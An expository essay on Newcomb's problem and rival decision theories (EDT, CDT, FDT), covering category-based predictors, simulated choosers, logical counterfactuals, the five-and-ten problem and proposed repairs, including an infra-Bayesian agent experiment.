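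Suppose that 80% of people are in category A, where 5% one-box, and 20% are in category B, where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B, he is right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, he can also forecast one-boxing for a random 13.9% of people in A. He is then right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

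Shafir and Tversky's experiment offers a little evidence that this kind of accuracy is achievable. The program they described to participants did not exist, but they later found a simple rule, based on answers to earlier questions, that would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, since Shafir and Tversky chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

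### What the chooser must not know

A chooser who knows too much about the predictor's method is no longer in a Newcomb problem. In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

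The same happens whenever she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people in it. That frequency is her probability that the box is full, whichever choice she considers. EDT and CDT can therefore conflict only if she doesn't know her category or doesn't know the frequency.

She might not know her category, which is plausible if it depends on brain volume or a gene. In the example with categories A and B, 15% of all people are one-boxers, and 11.56% are one-boxers whom the predictor forecasts correctly. If she one-boxes, her probability that the box is full is therefore 0.1156/0.15, or 77%, the same as the predictor's overall accuracy.

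She might instead know her category but have no idea how its members choose. If there are two equally large categories and she has the same expectations about both, her confidence in the forecast should again match the predictor's overall accuracy. If the categories differ in size, her confidence should differ from that accuracy. Neal calculates that when a predictor is 70% accurate overall and one category contains 80% of people, someone who knows she is in the smaller category should give the forecast about a 63% chance of being right. This breaks his condition that nothing else she knows should change that probability, but EDT still recommends one-boxing.

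Her private thoughts are harder to deal with, because she may come up with a clever new argument for two-boxing and doubt that a predictor who knows only her category foresaw it. Neal thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine a case where this does not happen, and he does not claim that anyone can rule it out in practice.

### From the smoking lesion to the boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing through four cases, starting with the ordinary smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. In the second case, the lesion affects how people decide instead of what they want. Everybody would enjoy smoking and knows that it does not cause cancer. Interviews find no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers, yet smokers get cancer more often. The only explanation left is that the lesion inclines people toward a decision rule, such as CDT, under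 which they should smoke.

The tickle defence does not work in this second case, because the agent has no telltale craving and learns about her lesion only by reaching a decision. EDT therefore seems to advise her not to smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke because, as before, a common cause explains the correlation, and abstaining would not remove that cause. Ahmed considers the case impossible, since a realistic lesion would make people smoke even if they had never heard of the correlation, so it could not work through their decision rule. Neal answers that we can imagine a world in which everyone has heard of it.

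The third case is the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. He estimates what share of the population would take one box. If it is more than half, he puts the million in every opaque box, and otherwise he leaves them all empty. The agent knows that the share is either 80% or 20%. Suppose she thinks these equally likely at first and considers herself a typical member of the population. If she one-boxes, her probability that most people one-box becomes

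(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, two-boxing would make her 80% confident that most people two-box. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing, while CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual.

"Why ain'cha rich?" is not a good argument for one-boxing here. All the opaque boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor because each treats her own choice as a sign of what most people do. Populations made up mostly of one-boxers are much richer than the others, as a one-boxer could point out, but no individual can choose which population she belongs to.

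Neal compares this case to voting in a large election, where one person's vote is very unlikely to change the result but is evidence of how many similar people will vote. He imagines a selfish but conscientious liberal who doesn't know how many other conscientious people, most of them conservatives, will vote. Under EDT, she has a reason to stay home even if voting is no burden, because her voting would be evidence that many of her opponents will vote too, which seems a strange reason not to vote.

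The fourth case is the standard problem with a predictor who uses categories. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and family ties, a predictor is right 80% of the time. He may be using church membership, library records or bowling scores, and the agent doesn't know which. Neal argues that if the agent knew exactly how her choice was connected with the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real.

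This is the usual dominance argument, with possible causal histories in place of the contents of the box, and an evidentialist can reject it for the usual reason. John Pollock imagined that a gene explains the predictor's success and that a $500 test would tell the agent which variant she has. After the test, even a follower of EDT would take both boxes, whatever the result. Neal asks why she doesn't just take both boxes without paying for the test. Ahmed replies that her choice is evidence about the contents until she has the result, but not afterwards. Evidentialists give the same reply about the friend who can see into the box.

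The series of cases is therefore unlikely to convert a committed evidentialist. But if she smokes in the ordinary lesion case only because of the tickle defence, she has to abstain in the second case or explain why EDT permits smoking there. Abstaining there seems almost as odd as in the original case. Neal suspects that people who smoke in the original case are reasoning causally, and that evidentialists devised the tickle defence afterwards to justify the same answer. He offers no data on this, and admits that his judgements about the second case are intuitive.

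### Does FDT still recommend one box?

MacAskill had already raised this problem for FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In one example, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only which country the agent comes from. In another, the predictor has painted the transparent box green because he knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will find the box hard to leave behind. The predictor does not run the agent's algorithm, or anything like it, in either case. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these connections as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes.

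MacAskill thinks this is true of most ways of predicting the choice. FDT would then two-box in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for proposing the theory. People who find one-boxing attractive do not usually ask first whether the predictor used a simulation.

Neal adds that FDT's defenders would no longer be able to use the argument from riches ("Why ain'cha rich?") against CDT. With the 77% accurate predictor described above, one-boxers win $770,000 on average and two-boxers win $231,000. If FDT recommends two-boxing and the predictor is equally accurate about FDT's followers, they also average $231,000, so the argument counts as much against FDT as against CDT.

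A defender of FDT could answer that its followers do badly because of the categories they belong to. Adopting another theory would not change their nationality or height, so it would not put the million in the box. This answer is reasonable, but it is very close to the two-boxer's claim that one-boxers had better opportunities. Anyone who gives this answer can no longer argue for FDT simply by comparing average winnings.

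Replying to MacAskill, Demski accepted that FDT two-boxes more often than one would like, but he doubted that one-boxing is right when the predictor's methods are this crude. He distinguished evidential Newcomb problems, where the act is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. The transparent-box problem is functional but not evidential. He suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to two-box in problems that are evidential but not functional, if there are any.

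### Whether group statistics depend on the decision function

Demski also questioned whether group statistics are independent of the agent's decision function. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this tale is part of the reason why a particular Scot two-boxes. When she imagines her decision function outputting one-boxing instead, perhaps she should imagine those 10% one-boxing too. That would change the predictor's figures for Scots, though Demski thought the change might be too small to affect the forecast.

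By FDT's calculation, one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of a one-boxing forecast by more than 0.001. Whether it does depends on how the predictor uses his statistics. Suppose a Scot's decision to one-box would raise the share of Scots who one-box from 30% to 40%. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for Scots as often as they one-box, that rise is worth $100,000 to her, and she should take one box. If he always forecasts what most Scots do, the rise changes nothing, but even a 1% chance of tipping the majority would be worth $10,000. If FDT allows such connections between her choice and the statistics, it will recommend one-boxing much more often than MacAskill expected.

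The predictor learned from earlier choosers who had decision functions of their own. Neal also considers the possibility that all their choices would change along with one's own, which he calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". It is less extravagant if the category consists of followers of FDT. They would all be applying one theory to one problem, so if it recommended something else, they would all have acted differently. For a category such as tall Canadians, it is hard to see why most of their choices should change.

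### When a small change reverses the advice

If FDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor who models the agent and two-boxing against one who relies on a correlation, it needs a clear boundary between the two kinds of predictor. MacAskill considers a physical process S, like the lesion, that makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. Here FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, S affects the money through another person, who examines S, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in. A defender of FDT would presumably want to call this a prediction and take one box. MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that the causal chain passes through a person, who might barely understand what he is doing.

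He also imagines gradually making S more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing, which he finds very implausible.

Demski replied that every theory that maximises expected value has sharp changes in its advice. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change in either value can reverse their order. For example, suppose a coin decides which of two causal structures an agent is in, and she should act differently in each. A slight change in the coin's bias can then reverse CDT's advice, even if her act remains equally good evidence about the outcome.

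In these examples, however, the two acts are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, so the choice matters little there. The same is true of FDT if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the forecast matches whatever the agent's function outputs with probability *d*, and is otherwise independent of her function. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*d* − $1,000 more than two-boxing. The advice changes at *d* = 0.001, where the acts are equally good, and the difference in value grows smoothly as *d* moves away from that point.

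But if a process either is or is not a model of the agent, a tiny change in S could raise *d* from zero to nearly one. The advantage of one-boxing would then jump from −$1,000 to almost $999,000. Demski's examples do not show that CDT jumps this much in response to such small changes. To avoid these jumps, FDT's defenders need an account of partial dependence, and Yudkowsky's error probabilities were only a makeshift account.

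### When the chooser may be the simulation

Neal doubts that statistics could make a predictor 99.99% accurate. A person's choice might depend on whether she happens to recall an old memory, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would also be conscious. The chooser then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

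CDT can recommend taking one box when the chooser is unsure whether she is the real person or a simulation. For example, it can do so if she thinks the two are equally likely and, in either case, wants the real person to get as much money as possible.

- If she is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000, because the boxes are already filled.
- If she is the simulation, her choice of one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box.

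The expected causal gain from one-boxing is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT favours one-boxing whenever her probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so she does not have to think the two possibilities equally likely. Neither one-boxing nor two-boxing dominates the other, since she doesn't know which role she has.

The argument depends on whether the chooser would care about the real person if she were a simulation. If she would not, like the selfish agent who took Right in Bomb, only the possibility that she is real matters to her, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that she isn't that person. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she should one-box as long as she would give the real person's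 winnings more than a thousandth of the weight she gives her own.

A causal theorist may also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, which requires the contents of the box to be settled before the agent chooses. An agent who may be the simulation cannot be sure that the contents are already settled. Neal is willing to accept this objection, but says that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible. Two-boxers might welcome that conclusion, because one-boxing is most appealing when the predictor hardly ever fails.

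Others may suppose, as Bentham's Bulldog did in Bomb, that the simulation is not conscious. Neal thinks the agent should then treat the predictor as she would treat one who used categories. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that a predictor might be accurate without an explicit simulation, but added that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person might be conscious too, though nobody knows whether it would be.

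It may not be possible to simulate a human this accurately. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown physical state without disturbing the original. Thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain, but Neal suspects that simulations of some people would still often choose differently from the people themselves. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he sets that case aside because the standard problem is about human choosers.

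If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, always taking one box may not be the best plan. Neal considers three simulations and a predictor who follows the majority. Each simulated chooser, like the real one, one-boxes with probability *p*. She has a three in four chance of being a simulation, and her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The remaining quarter of the time, she is real and one-boxing costs her $1,000. The two considerations balance when

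¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 = ¼ × $1,000

The best solution is *p* ≈ 0.99983. It earns only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but it shows that the real and simulated choosers can do better when they sometimes act differently. Neal takes this to refute the idea that they are one person who must make one choice. A follower of FDT can accept the result, because FDT requires the two choosers to share a policy, and a policy can include chance.

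Neal concludes that FDT may be superfluous. He thinks CDT is right to recommend two boxes when the predictor uses categories, and that it recommends one when the predictor uses a conscious simulation. But his view also contains a jump, because CDT's advice would change from two boxes to one, perhaps over a tiny physical difference, if a simulation gradually became more detailed until it was conscious. An agent who is unsure where consciousness begins can soften this jump, because the probability she assigns to being the simulation can rise gradually past 0.1%.

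Between the two extremes, there may be predictors who model the agent's reasoning quite accurately without creating anyone who could wonder whether she is the simulation. This is where FDT and CDT would still disagree, because FDT recommends one-boxing against such a predictor and CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal says that without a better understanding of consciousness, it is hard to know whether this middle ground exists. But the predictor in the usual story, who works from a good model of how someone reasons about two boxes and is right 99% of the time, seems to belong there.

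## What would follow if the same algorithm gave a different answer

Fiona one-boxes against a predictor who models her reasoning because she imagines that if her decision function gave a different output, the prediction would change too. But a function has only one output for a given input. If hers returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, it must do so, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. "If it had returned 'two-box', the opaque box would probably have been empty" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional with a logically impossible if-clause. FDT requires this conditional to be true and "if it had returned 'two-box', the box would still have been full" to be false, but it has no general account of why the two differ.

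The usual theory of counterfactuals, which comes from Stalnaker and Lewis, does not supply one. On this theory, we look at the closest possible worlds where the if-clause holds and check whether the rest of the conditional holds there too. An impossible if-clause holds in no possible world, so on Lewis's version every counterpossible is true by default, including both of the ones about Fiona's box. Some logicians add impossible worlds to the theory, as Daniel Nolan did in 1997, and formal work on the subject continues in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). But Fiona would also need to know which impossible worlds are closest.

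### What the FDT paper assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They want an operator that takes a false mathematical statement and adjusts the agent's probabilities to describe a world where the statement is true. It might give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define such an operator. An evidential version of FDT would instead need a definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical statement, and nobody has one.

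This is why "Functional Decision Theory" gives Fiona a ready-made graph. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box only because the graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction.

Having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function does not avoid the impossible supposition. She would go through a list of functions, work out how well she would do with each, and imitate the best. But the predictor has forecast the function she really uses, which is the one that goes through the list. For the forecast to match her choice, she must imagine him forecasting as if that function behaved like another one, which it cannot do.

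Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though that assumption may be contradictory, and people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because they can reason this way only while they do not know whether the conjecture is true. An agent who has worked out her own choice is more like someone who has read the proof and must still say what would follow if the theorem were false.

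MacAskill thinks the most natural answers to this question would be useless. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In that world, either mathematics as a whole and the laws of nature are different, or every statement is true because anything follows from a contradiction. He ends up imagining worlds without atoms or anything of value, which don't help an agent choose between boxes. He regards FDT as a "promissory note" rather than a theory until someone explains which consequences to keep.

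### The five-and-ten problem

The same difficulty can arise without a predictor. An agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it is surprisingly hard to write a program that reasons about its own behaviour and reliably makes that choice.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to show what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Standard models such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, place the agent outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) formally examines how that goes wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent and its world are two short programs, and each has access to the code of both. The world program pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time searching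 for a proof of some sentence of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes $10 it gets *y*". If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Surprisingly, the following argument suggests that it can find such a proof. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof.
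2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false if-clause is true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs.
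6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is about formal systems that can describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

The theorem shows that such a proof exists. Without the theorem, the argument would show only that taking the $5 is consistent with having the proof. Searching longer does not correct the mistake, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

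In a comment on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a reader objects that the agent seems to have forgotten that the other bill is worth $10, but the agent can also prove "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10". The two sentences do not contradict each other, because both are true of an agent that never takes the $10. The agent's mistake is to choose by a conditional that is true only because it does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of such a conditional spurious.

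They admit that they designed the program to bring out the problem, since it takes the $10 only by default. An agent that searches for proofs about both bills, shortest first, takes the $10 because there is a short, genuine proof that it pays more. But this outcome depends on luck. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long calculation to the part of the world program that pays $10. The genuine proof has to include that calculation and becomes longer, while the spurious proof doesn't need it and stays about as short.

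Slepnev's main example has an agent that receives a proof from a separate search program and checks that it is valid before acting on it. The search program looks only for a proof that the worse act is best. By Löb's theorem it finds a valid one, so the agent accepts the proof, takes the worse act and gets $5. An agent can therefore choose badly even if every argument it accepts is valid.

A little uncertainty often makes no difference. If the agent is 95% sure it faces this choice, it can still find the spurious proof for that case. It may not help either if the agent accepts that a hardware fault could make it take the $10, because it then treats taking the $10 as a sign of damage, like the follower of EDT who turned down $100 for fear of a cosmic ray.

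### Repairs

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries (2020)* describes a repair in which the agent defies any proof about what it will do. If it proves that it will not take the $10, it takes the $10. Suppose this agent could prove P. It can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10, and it cannot receive both $0 and $10, so it could prove that it will not take the $10. It would then take the $10, making that conclusion false. P therefore cannot be provable as long as the agent's proof system proves only truths.

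The repair works, but the agent must be prepared to do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't do it. It will never find such a proof if its proof system is sound, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove even its own consistency. The agent also cannot prove in advance what it will do, although someone with a stronger proof system may be able to.

In modal versions of UDT, the agent instead goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first act that it can prove will bring the payoff it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts at $10 and finds a proof that taking the $10 pays $10. It can't be misled by a proof that taking the $5 pays $10, because it would then take the $5 and get only $5, and a sound system can't prove something false. Proofs about acts it doesn't perform can't hurt it, because it acts on a proof only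 by performing the act that the proof is about.

This rule also gives the right result, by FDT's standards, in a simple Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the box if it returns "one-box". The world program then contains the agent's program twice, once in the forecast and once in the choice. No act can be proved to pay $1,001,000, since that would require the two runs to differ. One-boxing provably pays $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes. Nobody has to supply a graph, because the connection between forecast and choice follows from the world's code. In his replies to MacAskill, Demski offered modal UDT as evidence that the idea of logical counterfactuals has some merit, at least in toy models.

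But the rule assumes that the agent can tell whether a proof exists, however long, and in this simple form it cannot weigh a payoff that is only likely. It can also fail if the agent reasons better than the predictor. Such an agent may work out the prediction before it chooses, just as one might already know the digit of pi when the mugger asks for money. Taking both boxes then provably pays $1,000 more. Demski accepts that toy versions of FDT have this fault.

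Other repairs separate the agent from its world. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent consider, for each option, a copy of itself that takes that option immediately on reaching the decision. The agent then chooses the option whose copy provably does best. Because the copies are different programs, the agent doesn't have to imagine anything impossible. In Newcomb's problem, however, the result depends on which program the predictor studied. If he studied the original, changing the copy's last step doesn't change his prediction, so the agent two-boxes. If we assume he studied the copy, we must again specify what else changes with it.

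Alternatively, one can keep the agent's code out of its own proof system, so that the agent cannot deduce its choice. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that this brings back a barrier between the decision process and everything else. An agent behind such a barrier may fail to recognise its own program inside a predictor.

### Learning from random choices

Demski and Garrabrant also consider forcing the agent to try every act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will take the $10 now and then and learn that doing so yields $10. However, the agent must then sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson, because an act may have different results when nobody expects it.

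Their example is a candidate for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read her character perfectly and wants someone who would never steal. A single random theft might go unpredicted and pay very well. But if she concludes that stealing pays and makes it her habit, the interviewer will see this and not hire her.

The same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent usually one-boxes, and the predictor foresees her habits but not her random experiments. When she experiments with two-boxing, she gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so she makes two-boxing her habit. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty. When she experiments with one-boxing, she gets nothing instead of $1,000. In her experiments, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more, as CDT implies, and she never discovers that changing her habit cost her $999,000.

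People seem to manage without any of these repairs. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what would be true if she took the $5, perhaps that she would have to be blind. Demski and Garrabrant note that this does no harm, because the absurd idea still makes taking the $5 look worse. The formal agent instead has an absurd idea about taking the $10, which is the better option, and it has no way to detect the error.

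### When two processes run the same algorithm

Even with an account of what would follow if a given function had a different output, an agent using FDT would still need to know which objects in the world compute that function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter about which objects do.

MacAskill describes two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator is computing the negative of the sum. If it marks positive numbers there, both calculators are doing the same calculation in different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing inside the machines makes one interpretation correct. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would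 likewise depend on how one chose to interpret the predictor's simulation, so FDT could recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two under another.

A generous interpretation leads to the opposite problem. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, and a complicated process allows a great many mappings. Part of the US economy might match Fiona's decision function under one such mapping. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output.

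The calculators seem less troublesome for FDT than the economy. On either reading, both displays depend on the sum, and anyone who knows the two notations can work out one display from the other. So FDT could let both vary with the sum without deciding whether they run the same algorithm. MacAskill expects his objection to apply to this looser dependence as well, and the economy shows why, since one could match up the states there too. A defender might require a mapping that can be written down without first knowing how the economy behaves, because one made up afterwards would not help predict it. That would exclude many accidental matches, but it is only a first step towards the account FDT needs.

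Demski agreed that this is a big challenge for FDT and that a successful account must not imply that every algorithm is running everywhere. He replied that we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are running. For instance, he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it runs. This reply will not persuade someone who rejects that view of the mind. He also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, like a prior, so that two agents could reasonably differ about them. He admitted that the extra indeterminacy is still a disadvantage. It would be a considerable one here, because two followers of FDT with the same evidence and values could then disagree about Newcomb's problem.

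### Do EDT and CDT have the same problem?

Demski's main defence is that every decision theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals. He conceded that the lack of one would seem damning if some other approach could do without it.

He has good grounds for what he says about EDT, which cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to perform. Lewis answers that such an agent is no longer deliberating. That may be reasonable for people, but a program with access to its own code can become certain of what it will do before it has compared its options. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, lets an agent stay uncertain about what it has not yet deduced. This answers part of MacAskill's complaint that probabilities require certainty about every logical fact. But Demski says logical induction has so far produced only an uncertain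 version of EDT's conditionals, which agree with FDT in some problems but not in general.

Demski's argument is weaker against CDT. He first claimed that physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event also means supposing a different mathematical fact. A commenter replied that one can describe a physical system by equations, change its state and calculate what happens next. This breaks the laws of nature at one moment but contradicts no mathematics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. In the five-and-ten problem, a causal theorist can set the act to "take $10", follow the causal arrow to the payoff and get $10, even if the agent is certain to take the $5.

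Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if Fiona is deluded in thinking that she controls her function's output, a follower of CDT in a deterministic world is equally deluded about her act, since only one act is possible for her. This is a fair answer to the charge of delusion, but Fiona's task is still harder, because she has to imagine an output that logic rules out and not just an act that the past and the laws of nature rule out.

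Demski also pointed out, following Yudkowsky, that CDT, like FDT, takes its graph as given. But CDT can rely on Pearl's methods for learning its graph, and no such methods exist for FDT's non-causal arrows. Sjölander also uses structural equations, a standard tool of causal inference, to define EDT and CDT without ambiguity. Demski doubts that the causal graph is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact copy of itself might conclude that it controls both players before it discovers that they run on separate computers. That seems plausible, but as Demski himself says, a robot that reaches this conclusion by treating a logical connection as a causal one has learned it by accident. CDT therefore shares part of the difficulty, since its followers must still decide which piece of the world counts as their act, but it does not need FDT's counterpossibles.

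### Agents that compare policies in a given model

One way to avoid such conditionals is to write a model of the world that takes the agent's policy as an input. The agent then compares the results of different inputs and never has to suppose that a fixed function gave another answer. Demski's game trees do this, and so do some recent learning agents based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020.

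A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent still counts their value, so its later choices agree with its original plan, as an updateless agent's do.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the other. The agent chooses a probability *p* of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy *α* reads this policy, not the act that results from it, and forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The average reward is therefore

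10 × [*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*)

Raising *p* from 0 to 1 changes the average reward by 20*α* − 11, so one-boxing is better whenever *α* is above 0.55. EDT's formula from the original problem gives the same cutoff for these prizes. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing earns 9 on average and always two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above the cutoff, two-boxed below it and earned the best available reward. Aryal and colleagues report equally good results in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

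Many learning agents would do worse. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and others that agents which learn the values of individual acts can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies that still look best to an agent that has already adopted them. In Newcomb's problem, these agents can settle only on two-boxing, for the same reason that random experiments mislead.

However, the infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism contributes nothing to its success here. It knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and no unfavourable hypothesis to guard against. An ordinary program that maximised average reward over the same policies would make the same choices. Pessimism does matter in another experiment, where the player may occasionally lose 1,000 on the better of two slot machines. In worlds that were nearly always dangerous, the infra-Bayesian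 agent's median shortfall from the best possible play was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that had wrongly expected safety. In worlds that were nearly always safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

The Newcomb experiment shows that an agent can one-box without reasoning about impossible cases if someone tells it how the forecast varies with its policy. This information serves the same purpose as the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares give to Fiona. A causal theorist would write a model in which the forecast stays fixed while the agent compares policies. With that model, the same program would take both boxes.
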